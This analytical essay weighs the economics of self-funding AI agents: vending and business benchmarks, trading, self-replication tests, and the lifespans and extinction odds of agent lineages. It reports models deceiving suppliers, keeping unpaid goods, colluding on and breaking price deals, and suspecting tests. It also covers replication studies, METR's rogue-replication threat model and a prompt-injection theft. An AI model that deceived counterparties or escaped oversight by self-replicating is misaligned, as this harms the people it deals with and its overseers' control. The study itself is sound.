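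$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{human cost},\ \text{cheapest successful AI cost})}{\sum \text{human cost}}$$

Autoflation measures the buyer's savings. When every AI fails a project, the buyer uses the human version, and the calculation excludes the money spent on the failed attempts. Suppose an agent spends $50 on each of ten $200 projects and completes one. The buyer's total falls from $2,000 to $1,850, so autoflation is 7.5 per cent. But the agent has spent $500 to earn at most $200.

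Higher scores on the index wouldn't show that an agent could run a freelance business. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research institute Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. A customer buying a single logo may be less demanding than an employer, so this result doesn't rule out freelance income.

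### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, built a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Its score is the money it has at the end. This version added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

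OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, nearly three times the $5,478 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had averaged. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

It is unclear whether token costs have been deducted from these balances. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unsigned summary, reports that the agent is told its output costs $100 per million tokens, and that one run uses 60 to 100 million. That would come to $6,000 to $10,000 for the year. If the simulation deducts this, GPT-6 Astra's business could pay for an expensive model. But a bill of $115 to $190 a week would use up the initial $500 within about a month unless sales grew quickly, so one of the figures may be wrong, or the charge may not actually be deducted.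 Epoch AI mentions daily fees but no token charge.

The bill could be much lower at real prices. The same output from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the posting agent's model, would cost $72 to $120, though that model might also earn less. Simulated dollars can't pay a real bill, and somebody else paid to run the models tested.

The agents also know or suspect that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth after recalling the research paper that describes the simulation. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. It might trade more boldly with real suppliers, so its low rank may understate its ability. But a model that remembers how the simulation calculates demand has an advantage it wouldn't have in a real market.

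Some of the simulated profit came from cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier could demand payment or stop delivering, so these balances may overstate what the same methods would earn over several years.

### Real shops and small businesses

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in a San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, named Claudius, managed the stock, prices and orders for several weeks. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first because of a discount scheme and other errors. Because Anthropic makes Claude, the shop didn't depend on an outside company that would cut it off if it failed to pay.

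Two agents ran a similar shop at the Wall Street Journal's offices, one operating a large vending kiosk and the other acting as its chief executive. They started with $1,000. According to Futurism, they ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was ruined.

A well-run shop of this kind that made 65 cents on each drink would need to sell 107 drinks a month to cover the posting agent's $69 budget, and about 7,000 to cover the coding agent's $4,546. It would also need a person to stock the shelves. One hour of work a week at $20 would add about $87 a month in wages, which is more than the posting agent's budget.

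In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own online businesses, open them to real customers and compete to make the most profit. Qu and colleagues had complained that no comprehensive benchmark measured both revenue and operating cost, and this one is close to what they asked for. Eight of the listed businesses had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. Same Day Funeral Programs lost $503 with two sales, while Exhibit Volume lost $18 without selling anything. The true losses are larger if these figures leave out the cost of running the models.

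These are early results, and many human businesses also lose money at first. Still, the results differ sharply from those in the simulation, where the machine already exists and customers come to it. A new website has to attract visitors, and the eight businesses made 11 sales in total, which suggests that finding customers was a large part of the problem.

Andon Labs also lists a market, a café and a radio station among its real-world projects. Full accounts from one of these, including the model bill, rent and wages, would be better evidence than any simulation.

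The other reports of agents earning money are anecdotes. Qu and colleagues cite one by Benavides (2025) about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in payments from a platform within a week, or about 10 cents a post. They don't give the agent's costs, so it's unclear whether it made a profit. They note that the model MiniMax M2.5 can cost about a dollar an hour to run. At that rate, a week of continuous work would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for the server and other expenses.

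One good week is also weak evidence that the next will be good. The platform could change what it pays or ban an account that publishes nearly 300 posts a day. Someone presumably had to open that account. Pip, the agent that emailed strangers for work, is a smaller example. The $8 that Bronsdon paid it would cover three and a half days of the posting agent's costs.

### Trading

Trading seems to suit an unknown agent because the agent doesn't have to find customers or gain their trust. Qu and colleagues list trading as a possible source of income and cite several studies of trading agents, but they report no profits from those agents.

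A trader's income depends on how much money it has to invest. Suppose an agent trades with $10,000 and consults a model every three minutes. If each call is as long as the posting agent's and uses the same cheap model, the calls cost about $52 a month. A server at $44 brings the total to $96 a month, or $1,152 a year. The agent must earn 11.5 per cent a year after trading fees to cover these costs. With $1,000, it would need to earn 115 per cent.

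Contests in which models trade real money can test whether an agent could live on trading profits, but a short contest can't separate skill from luck. Suppose six models enter, none has any skill, and each has an even chance of making a profit. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one makes a profit is 63 in 64. If they all bet on the same rising market, all six may make a profit.

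Showing that a trader has skill can take far longer than any contest. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, and its yearly results have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, which is plausible for cryptocurrency. After $T$ years, the uncertainty in its average result is $50/\sqrt{T}$ percentage points. It would take 100 years for the agent's advantage to be twice as large as this uncertainty. A ranking by account balance also leaves out the cost of running the model unless the organiser deducts it.

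A profitable trader could still go bankrupt. If the agent with $10,000 clears $500 a year after all its bills and its results vary by $5,000 a year, the ruin formula from earlier gives it a 67 per cent chance of eventually losing everything. This assumes its bets stay the same size. It could make smaller bets as its money ran low, but its server would cost the same, so it would need a higher percentage return to cover that bill.

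One mistake can also cost more than years of trading would earn. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 in cryptocurrency to an attacker who had injected a command, and nobody can reverse either payment.

### Why a capable agent may make no profit

Even if agents do all this work well, they may not profit from it. When many sellers can do a job equally well, buyers choose the cheapest, and the price falls towards the cost of doing it. The coding agent described earlier needs 76 cents per repair to cover its costs. A rival that gets equally good results at the lowest effort setting would need only about 23 cents, so it could charge 30 cents and still make a profit. At that price, the first agent would lose 46 cents per repair. More rivals using the cheaper method would push the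 price down towards 23 cents.

Sellers could try to prevent this by agreeing on a minimum price. Andon Labs tested competing agents that could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street. According to the news site TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

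The incentive to break such an agreement is strong. Suppose the three machines sell 300 drinks a day between them. At $2.15, each sells 100 and makes a $65 profit. If one charges $2.14 and attracts all the customers, it makes $192. The others then have to cut their prices too, and each cut brings everyone closer to $1.50, where there is no profit left to pay for a model.

In a later test with three different models, the agents didn't collude, and all three ended with less money than when they ran alone. The average balance was 27 per cent lower for GPT-6 Sol, at $10,530, 25 per cent lower for Grok 4.7 and 12 per cent lower for Opus 5.5. Price competition probably explains part of the fall, but the machines also shared one location, so each may have had fewer customers.

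An agent with no owner has to compete against agents that have one. A company can buy the same model at the same price, so the ownerless agent has no advantage in its largest cost. It saves its owner's share of the profit, but competition makes that share small. It also has several handicaps that a company's agent doesn't have:

- It has no legal name. Mazeika and colleagues recruited freelancers with verified Upwork accounts, who had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs. An agent that can't verify its identity can't build up such a record there under its own name.
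- It has no credit history, so it must pay for each job's computing before the customer pays. Suppose it has $500 and each freelance project costs $150 to attempt. It can afford three attempts, and at Fable 5's success rate there is a 60 per cent chance that all three fail.
- It has little recourse if a customer refuses to pay. If one in ten doesn't pay, it must charge the others 11 per cent more to earn the same amount.

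Cryptocurrency helps with the last of these. An agent can ask for payment in advance, as sellers do with x402. This moves the risk to the customer, who can't easily sue an agent with no owner and may want a lower price in return. Alternatively, a smart contract can hold the customer's money and release it on delivery, which Marino and Juels say effectively guarantees payment. This works well when a program can check the delivery, such as a file that must pass a test, but less well for an advertising video, because someone has to decide whether the video is good enough.

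Customers may also move their spending to work that is harder for agents to do alone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and take more hours. This suggests that some of the money AI creates is going to people who can use AI on bigger projects, but it doesn't show how much agents could earn.

### Markets too small for people

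The best argument that an agent can live on its earnings is that it needs very little money. The projects in the Remote Labor Index paid people about $22 an hour on average. The average x402 payment is 11 cents, which a person would earn at that rate in 18 seconds, hardly enough time to read a request. An agent can answer the request profitably, at any hour. An agent might therefore be able to live on some services that no person would bother to sell.

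Small markets may also have less competition. Suppose customers spend $100 a month on some specialised data. One agent with the posting agent's costs could serve them all and make a $31 profit. If a second, identical agent took half the customers, each agent would receive $50 and lose $19. A newcomer that expected this would stay away, so the first agent could keep its profit even though others could do the same work.

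This protection is weak against a newcomer with lower costs. An operator that served five such markets from one server would spend about $34 a month on each, so it could profit with half the customers while the original agent lost money. A self-funding agent could expand in the same way, but so could a company, which could raise the money more easily.

The agent also has to find a suitable market, and failed attempts cost money. The eight businesses from Make Me a Million-Bench lost an average of $143 each. Suppose that every failure costs this much and that one idea in ten leads to a business making $31 a month in profit. An agent would spend about $1,285 on nine failures before its first success and then need almost three and a half years to recover that money.

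## Can an agent pay for its own successors?

An agent needs enough money to start a successor, the technical ability to set it up, and some reason to expect that it will earn enough to cover its own costs. A copy of a profitable agent does the same work for the same customers, so it may take half of the original's income rather than bring in more.

### A contract that sells pictures of itself

Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami built one of the simplest examples, described in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*. Each contract stores a genome, which a drawing program turns into a picture of a coloured, branching figure. People can buy the picture as a non-fungible token, a blockchain record of who owns a single item. When the contract has saved enough Ether, Ethereum's currency, it copies itself with random changes to the genome. These changes affect how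 the offspring looks and behaves, and contracts whose pictures sell well leave more descendants.

Ethereum runs a smart contract's code only when someone sends the contract a transaction, so Masumori and colleagues made their contract pay whoever triggers it more than the transaction fee. That person decides when the code runs, and the code determines what happens next.

In 2022 the design produced 225 contracts on Rinkeby, an Ethereum test network. This shows that the copying worked, but because currency on a test network is free, it is little evidence of whether anyone would pay real money for the pictures.

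Copying was cheap because each offspring stores only its own genome and uses the functions of one shared contract. A fault in that contract would affect the whole family. A contract that sells nothing can stay on Ethereum indefinitely, because Ethereum charges for actions, not for keeping an idle program. An agent on a rented server has to pay even when it sells nothing, so its offspring need an income soon after they start.

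### Who keeps the offspring's money?

Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent could reproduce once its savings exceed a set amount, called its replication budget. They describe three ways of dividing the money between the offspring and the developer who launched the first agent. Suppose ten offspring each make a profit of $31 a month, like the data-selling agent in the previous section.

| Arrangement | Developer's monthly income | Developer's control |
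|---|---|---|
| Each offspring has its own wallet | $0 | None through money |
| All share one wallet with the developer | Up to $310 | Can stop them by withdrawing the funds |
| Each has its own wallet and pays a 20% tax | Up to $62 | Can take only the tax already paid |

In the taxed arrangement, an offspring pays only when its private balance is above a chosen threshold. The developer gets an income from the offspring but can't take the money they run on.

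Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed arrangements to appear first because they reward the developer. They also argue that developers could profit from giving up control, since an agent that doesn't depend on any single platform is harder to disrupt. This is a good argument for the taxed arrangement, but it doesn't explain why a developer seeking profit would give the offspring fully independent wallets, since none of the offspring's profits would reach the developer. Qu and colleagues' other explanation, that some people may release such agents as experiments, fits that case better.

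A shared wallet lets copies that earn a surplus cover the bills of copies that run short. But because every copy can spend the money, one large mistaken payment can bankrupt them all. Automaton gives each offspring a separate wallet, which limits such a loss to one agent.

### When does a line of agents die out?

According to Qu and colleagues, a lineage persists if working copies come online faster than other parties remove them. An agent that can't pay its host also disappears, so bankruptcies have to count as removals. The rate of new copies divided by the rate of removals, both measured per agent, is $m$, the average number of offspring that an agent funds before it is removed.

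If $m$ is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last on average, and the lineage dies out. With $m = 0.9$, a lineage that starts with one agent averages ten agents in total, including the first. The lineage also dies out if $m$ is exactly 1 and the number of offspring varies at all, because eventually a generation leaves no offspring.

A lineage can still die out when $m$ is above 1. Let $q$ be the probability that the line descending from one agent ends. If that agent has $n$ offspring, all $n$ of their lines must end, which has probability $q^n$ if they are independent. Suppose the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur when they happen at a steady average rate. Averaging $q^n$ over that distribution gives

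$$q = e^{-m(1-q)}$$

The smallest solution is the probability of extinction:

| Average offspring per agent | Chance that the lineage dies out |
|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 100% |
| 1.2 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 42% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 6% |

Most of the risk that a line of agents dies out comes early. If agents average 1.5 successors each, there is a 22 per cent chance that the first agent has none. If five unrelated agents start separate lines, there is a 1.3 per cent chance that all five die out.

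The Poisson distribution may understate the risk of extinction for real agents. If an agent can fail at any time and produces offspring at a steady rate until it does, many agents fail before producing any and a few produce a large number. With an average of $m$ offspring per agent, the chance of extinction is then $1/m$, or 67 per cent for $m = 1.5$.

### What would a successor cost?

Suppose the data-selling agent, which spends $69 a month, gives each offspring enough money for six months, or $414. At a profit of $31 a month, the agent needs a little over 13 months to save that much. Agents with an average lifespan of 12 months would fund 0.9 offspring each on average, so the lineage would die out, while a lifespan of 20 months would raise the figure to 1.5.

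A developer's tax comes out of the same profit that funds offspring. If the developer takes 20 per cent of all profit, the average number of offspring per agent falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the chance of extinction rises from 42 to 69 per cent under the Poisson assumption. A tax of a third or more makes extinction certain. A developer who wants the income to continue would do better to set the tax threshold high enough that agents can save for offspring before they pay it.

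The agent could also give each offspring enough money for one month instead of six. It could then fund a new one about every ten weeks, but each would have only a month to find customers.

Finding those customers is probably the largest cost. If the offspring sells the same data to the same buyers, it and its parent both lose money, like the two competitors in the previous section, so it needs its own market. Under that section's assumptions, an agent spends about $1,285 on failed ideas before finding one that works. Adding the $414 brings the cost of a successful offspring to about $1,700, which takes four and a half years to save. Agents would have to last nearly seven years on average to fund 1.5 offspring each.

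An agent that finds a second market could serve it from its existing server instead of starting a new agent. With five markets, a separate agent for each would cost about $35 a month more per market. The extra spending protects against losing everything when one host closes an account, but only if parent and offspring don't fail for the same reason.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which has a $5,000 reserve and a 37 per cent risk of ruin, gives half its reserve to an offspring that finds an equally good but unrelated income. Each then has a 61 per cent chance of going bankrupt, and the chance that both do is still 37 per cent. If they depend on the same platform and always have their good and bad months together, the chance that both go bankrupt is 61 per cent, so the lineage would have been safer with one agent.

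### The family tree at Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the only case with several generations to count, and the counts come from the family tree that Hu and Rong cite. Parent agents paid for their offspring by selling tokens, so the counts depend on token buyers rather than paying customers.

| Generation | Agents | Offspring | Offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
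| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Growth compounds across generations, so the overall change is the product of the first four ratios, 2 × 3 × 0.67 × 0.25, or about 1. Their average, 1.48, is misleadingly high. After four rounds of reproduction, the newest generation had one member, the same as the first, and that member left no offspring.

Dividing all 13 births by all 14 agents gives 0.93, which doesn't help either. The result is below 1 for any family that starts with one agent, even a thriving family of a million, because every member except the first counts as a birth.

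A steady average of one offspring per agent would be unlikely to produce these numbers. The first three agents had eight offspring, and under the Poisson assumption an average of 1 would produce eight or more only about 1 per cent of the time. The other 11 agents had five offspring, and the same average would produce five or fewer about 4 per cent of the time. This suggests that the average started well above 1 and then fell below it, as expected if the token market was funding the births. The evidence is weaker than these percentages imply, because the split between early and late generations was chosen after seeing the results, and one extra birth in the fourth generation would have doubled that generation's ratio.

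The agents also weren't independent. They all sold tokens to the same kind of buyer in the same falling market, so they usually had bad months at the same time. Hu and Rong's data therefore can't be used to estimate how often such a lineage would survive. That would take many separate lineages, started at different times.

### Can agents copy themselves?

Many tests of self-replication involve copying a whole AI model, which is harder than what most self-funding agents need to do. An agent that pays a company to use its model only has to rent another server and give the new copy its instructions, some memory and some money, although every copy then depends on the same company.

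RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers both kinds of skill. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 per cent. The strongest models did best at simplified tasks that involved getting money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it.

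Outside the tests, getting money seems to be the difficult part. The online businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money overall, whereas setting up a program on a rented server is routine. The UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row without being noticed. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score on the tests wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being told.

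Other results vary widely. *SOCK* (2025), which introduced a separate benchmark, found significant obstacles to persistent self-replication in the models it tested. In May 2026, the safety group Palisade Research reported much higher scores for some models, listed in Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models in 33 and 19 per cent. The Qwen models copied themselves, while Claude and GPT-5.4 installed a Qwen model because their own files aren't public.

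The value of $m$ depends on the number of attempts each copy makes as well as on these success rates. If every copy made one attempt and succeeded 81 per cent of the time, each would leave an average of 0.81 copies and the line would end. With two attempts each, the average would be 1.62.

Palisade's models also broke into computers that had deliberate weaknesses. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said that moderate monitoring could make the results look far less alarming. He pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. A host has no reason to keep out an agent that pays, but the agent must pay for every copy.

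In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers warned that small models might be able to copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices in only months. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, could replicate but struggled to complete the whole process. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments were simplified and that the controlling model ran elsewhere. In a self-funding lineage, copies that rely on a model elsewhere still need somebody to pay for it.

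In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems. O'Reilly makes a similar point about Palisade's results, noting that malicious software has been copying itself for decades.

### How large could a population grow?

The best-known estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do. In 2024 it analysed "rogue replication", in which agents beyond human control earn money, buy computing power and multiply. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication and thought the agents might multiply until they could do the work of millions of people.

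METR's example of a source of income was email fraud against businesses, so the estimate doesn't show that honest work could support so many agents. If each human-equivalent cost as much as the coding agent described earlier, a million of them would cost about $55 billion a year. All the x402 payments that Visa accepted as genuine in roughly the protocol's first year came to $19 million. That would have paid for about 350 coding agents for a year, or 23,000 of the small posting agents, if all of it had gone to them.

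Growth would also be slow at the profits assumed above. If agents last 20 months on average and each spends its entire profit of $31 a month on offspring that cost $414 each, the expected number of agents doubles about every 28 months. Growing from one agent to a million would take about 46 years, even if finding new markets cost nothing.

The fictional "Rogue Replication Timeline" for *AI 2027* describes a much faster pace. The first rogue agents appear in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November, with 70 per cent of them trying to make money. Starting from one agent, the population would have to double about every nine days for five months. Each agent would have to earn enough in nine days to pay its own bills and start another. No published account of the agents released so far describes profits close to that or a population that large.

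METR's priorities have changed since the estimate. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of the analysis, METR gave less priority to a specific test threshold for rogue replication and more to general autonomy and the ability to adapt. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR focused on agents already working inside AI companies and concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. If such a group used the company's computers, it wouldn't need to earn anything.

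## How long can such an agent last without people?

An agent can stop because it runs out of money, or because something breaks it or shuts it down while it can still pay. The ruin formula covers only the first case. The longest-running agents so far had people looking after them, so there is little evidence of how long a solvent agent would last unattended.

### Agents that stopped with money left

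build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have ended on a website where people pay a deposit to launch an agent. The introduction says their deposits ran out, but the labels contradict this. Of the 20 agents at the top of the list, six have the label "budget exhausted" and five "user killed". The other nine, all from February and March 2026, have no label. The five that users shut down had completed a median of 36 cycles, or wake-ups, compared with just over 200 for the six that spent their whole budget. One of the five, paid-api-2, had just received the first call to the service it was selling.

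The labels don't always show the underlying cause. In its last message, an agent called entrepreneur reported that its commands weren't executing. It presumably kept paying for model calls that achieved nothing, so a software fault would have looked like bankruptcy.

People also ended most of the daimon network, a group of agents meant to wake every 30 minutes. *Network Post-Mortem* (thoth, 2026), an unverified account by one of the agents, reports that 38 agents registered and that their operators paid for the models and kept the programs running. The agent daimon stopped after three cycles, on 21 February 2026. Another, golem, stopped after 116 cycles, or 58 hours if it kept to schedule. By 28 February, only thoth was known to be running, and its operator was still paying.

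That day, 1.365 ETH disappeared from the network's treasury. The operator confirmed the loss but didn't explain it. A stolen key is one possibility. thoth concludes that the theft ended the network, but daimon had stopped a week earlier, so the operators' loss of interest is a better explanation.

No published account describes an independent host shutting down a self-funding agent that was paying its bills. Qu and colleagues expect an agent to last a long time if it treats its hosts as disposable and rents new ones as needed. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, found that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud servers. Some hosts that take cryptocurrency skip these checks.

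An agent can't restore a suspended account by moving to a new server, and a suspension may have silenced the original Spore.fun agent. Hu and Rong warn that domain registrars and crypto exchanges can also cut agents off.

A model company can withdraw the model an agent uses, though there is no documented case of this ending a self-funding agent. The agent could switch to another model if its software allowed it. An open-weight model is safer because its files are public, so another company can host it.

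The best-documented case involves a software fault. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents started in about March 2026, each with a monthly budget. An agent counts as dead when it has spent the whole budget. At first, a timer woke the agents every five minutes, including dozens of times a night. Each waking cost a few cents, and most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. Without the first change, the agents would have kept wasting most of their money.

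### An agent that pays for every step

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent that can't continue when its balance is too low. It runs on devnet, a test network for the Solana blockchain. The agent is a tiny neural network that can't read or write text. Its behaviour is determined by 416 numbers, called weights. A fixed formula generates these weights from the agent's private key, so nobody can swap in a different network unnoticed.

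Each cycle has four steps:

1. The network combines its previous state with five input numbers and produces five output numbers.
2. A program on a workstation generates a cryptographic proof that the registered network did this calculation. The proof doesn't reveal the key.
3. The program signs the result with the agent's key and submits it to devnet.
4. A smart contract on devnet checks the proof and the signature, then records the agent's new state.

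In the main run, an agent called alice paid no charge for individual steps. It completed 166 cycles in 2.36 days, about one every 20 minutes, and devnet accepted every transaction. The program on the workstation restarted twice, once after a network outage, and each time continued from the state recorded on the blockchain.

A separate run, with an agent called charlie, added the charge. The operator put 0.012 SOL in charlie's account. The smart contract took 0.00001 SOL at each step and would reject the next step once the balance fell to 0.01 SOL. After 168 steps, charlie had 0.01032 SOL left, enough for another 32 steps. Suzuki also drained another agent's account below the limit, and devnet rejected its next step.

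The charged run shows that the rule works, but not that the agent could support itself. The starting balance and the fee limited the agent to 200 steps, and it could neither earn money nor reduce its spending. Suzuki writes that "an agent that also earns its keep is not yet realised". The log for this run has no timestamps, so it doesn't show how long the agent ran.

The fee wasn't a real cost either, because devnet currency is free and worthless. The operator supplied the workstation and its electricity, which were the real costs. Generating 168 proofs took about 147 minutes on a graphics processor. That much time would cost about $11 at the $4.40 an hour that Phala charges for its cheapest enclave with a suitable processor.

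Suzuki lists four conditions for the agent to continue. It must have enough money, Solana must keep producing blocks, someone must run the program that generates the proofs, and the holder of a second key must sign the agent's input at every step. The operator controlled the proof program and the second key, so the operator could have stopped the agent at any time regardless of its balance.

Other failures would be permanent. If a thief copies the agent's private key, the rules include no way to replace it, and the only remedy is to register a new agent with a new key. On 2 August 2026, Suzuki irreversibly gave up the power to change the smart contracts, so no one can alter the rules, even to fix a fault.

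### Charging the agent for repairs

An agent's wallet doesn't show the cost of unpaid repairs, so the agent can appear profitable when it would lose money if it paid for them. Masumori and colleagues created accounts for their agents, repaired failures and built tools that the agents requested. A seventh agent, kei, made some of the code changes under human supervision.

The data-selling agent from earlier earns $100 a month and spends $69, so it appears to make a $31 profit. The table subtracts the cost of unpaid human work from that profit at two hourly rates. The lower rate, $22, is roughly what the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned. The higher rate, $60, is an assumed rate for an experienced programmer.

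| Unpaid work per month | Profit at $22 an hour | Profit at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $31 | $31 |
| 1 hour | $9 | −$29 |
| 4 hours | −$57 | −$209 |
| 10 hours | −$189 | −$569 |

The agent covers its full costs only if it needs less than 85 minutes of human work a month at the lower rate, or 31 minutes at the higher one. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 reserve needs four hours a month at $60 an hour. Judging by its wallet alone, it could run indefinitely, but if it had to pay for the work, the reserve would last two years.

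The developers' work may have subsidized Spore.fun's agents by more than their servers cost. Hu and Rong don't report how long the developers spent on the two rounds of countermeasures against snipers. If two programmers spent three eight-hour days on each round, they worked 96 hours in total, worth $5,760 at $60 an hour, or $411 for each of the 14 agents. Five months on the posting agent's server would cost $220.

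An agent's costs should include unpaid work only if people do it because that agent, or its family, needs it. ElizaOS's developers would improve it whether or not any particular agent existed, so their work shouldn't count. Similarly, a shop that uses free software isn't insolvent just because volunteers maintain the software. A ten-hour repair at $60 an hour costs $600, or $6 per agent if it fixes the same fault in 100 of them.

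Agents may also be able to buy repairs from other agents for much less than human repairs would cost. The coding agent described earlier needs to charge 76 cents per repair, so ten repairs a month would cost $7.60 and leave the data-selling agent with a profit of about $23. But an agent has to detect a fault before it can order a repair, which it can't do if it has crashed. Two agents on different hosts could monitor each other, though a fault in shared software might stop both.

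In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents couldn't yet operate alone for long periods. It found that they lose track of their progress on longer tasks and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles. This may soon be out of date, because the report also estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### How long named agents have lasted

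The table gives the last confirmed activity of each agent, which isn't necessarily when it stopped.

| Agent | Launch | Source of money | Last confirmed activity | Maintained by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | July 2024 | A grant and gifts of tokens | January 2025 (token sale) | Andy Ayrey, then a foundation |
| tee_hee_he | 29 October 2024 | Its makers | About 5 November 2024 | Nous Research and Teleport/Flashbots |
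| Original Spore.fun agent | Late December 2024 | Its own token | 24 January 2026 | Phala's team |
| Adam and Eve | Late December 2024 | Their own tokens | Stopped by 18 May 2025 | Phala's team |
| First automaton | By 17 February 2026 | Not documented | February 2026 (Wen's claim) | Conway Research |
| golem | Unknown | Its operator | Stopped by 28 February 2026 | Its operator |
| thoth | Unknown | Its operator | 28 February 2026 | Its operator |
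| sami | About March 2026 | Research budget and some earnings | About August 2026 | Masumori and colleagues |
| base-bridge | Unknown | A user's deposit | 11 May 2026 (950 cycles) | Not documented |
| alice and charlie | By August 2026 | Their operator | By August 2026 | Suzuki |
| Pip | By September 2026 | Freelance work | September 2026 | Not documented |

The original Spore.fun agent lasted 13 months, the longest confirmed lifespan. The list can't be used to calculate a typical lifespan, because it includes only agents that somebody wrote about and many dates are incomplete. No agent on the list is known to have paid all its own costs and run for a year without repairs.

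The best candidate for an agent that survived without people is sami, from the OpenLife experiment. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that each of the six agents received $600 and no supervision. Five ran out of money, and sami survived by freelancing. But Masumori and colleagues describe people repairing failures, which contradicts the claim that the agents were unsupervised.

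If sami did last five months on $600, it needn't have earned much, because an agent with the posting agent's costs of $69 a month could run for nearly nine months on that sum with no income. But Masumori and colleagues report that the agents had earned their first outside income by mid-June, so both earnings and low spending may have helped sami survive. Separating their effects would require sami's monthly accounts.

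### Could an agent outlive its owner?

Two works of speculative design from 2026 imagine agents that run after their owners die. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a person writes instructions for an agent that will start after their death and have its own money and some of their records. The paper claims that "an agent can, today, buy its own inference." Its example is Venice.ai, which sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account.

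The claim is probably true, but it only covers whether an agent can make the purchase. An agent meant to last for decades would have to keep finding suppliers, replacing models and repairing its software. The project hasn't tested this, because its website lets people write and rehearse their instructions but doesn't activate any agents. Botao Amber Hu is an author of the two speculative designs and of the Spore.fun case study that the paper cites, so the three works aren't independent evidence.

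*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* includes a careful plan for a shortage of money. The agent would spend only the yield on its endowment. If the yield fell, it would reduce its activity in stages and eventually become dormant. At an assumed yield of 4 per cent a year, the posting agent would need an endowment of about $20,700 to cover its costs. Anyone could add money later, and one participant imagined grandchildren sending the agent cryptocurrency as an offering to their ancestor.

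The design depends on people in other ways. If the agent's operator disappears, the agent stays dormant until someone with a copy of its memories restarts it for a reward. The blockchain, according to the paper, also lasts only while people maintain its software and computers.

Hu and Fangting call a stopped agent bankrupt rather than dead, but that description doesn't cover agents that lose their keys or stop because of a fault, which more money wouldn't restart. They do recognise that an owner monitors and corrects an agent in ways that are easy to overlook. They expect that without this oversight, an agent's behaviour will drift until it does whatever keeps money coming in.

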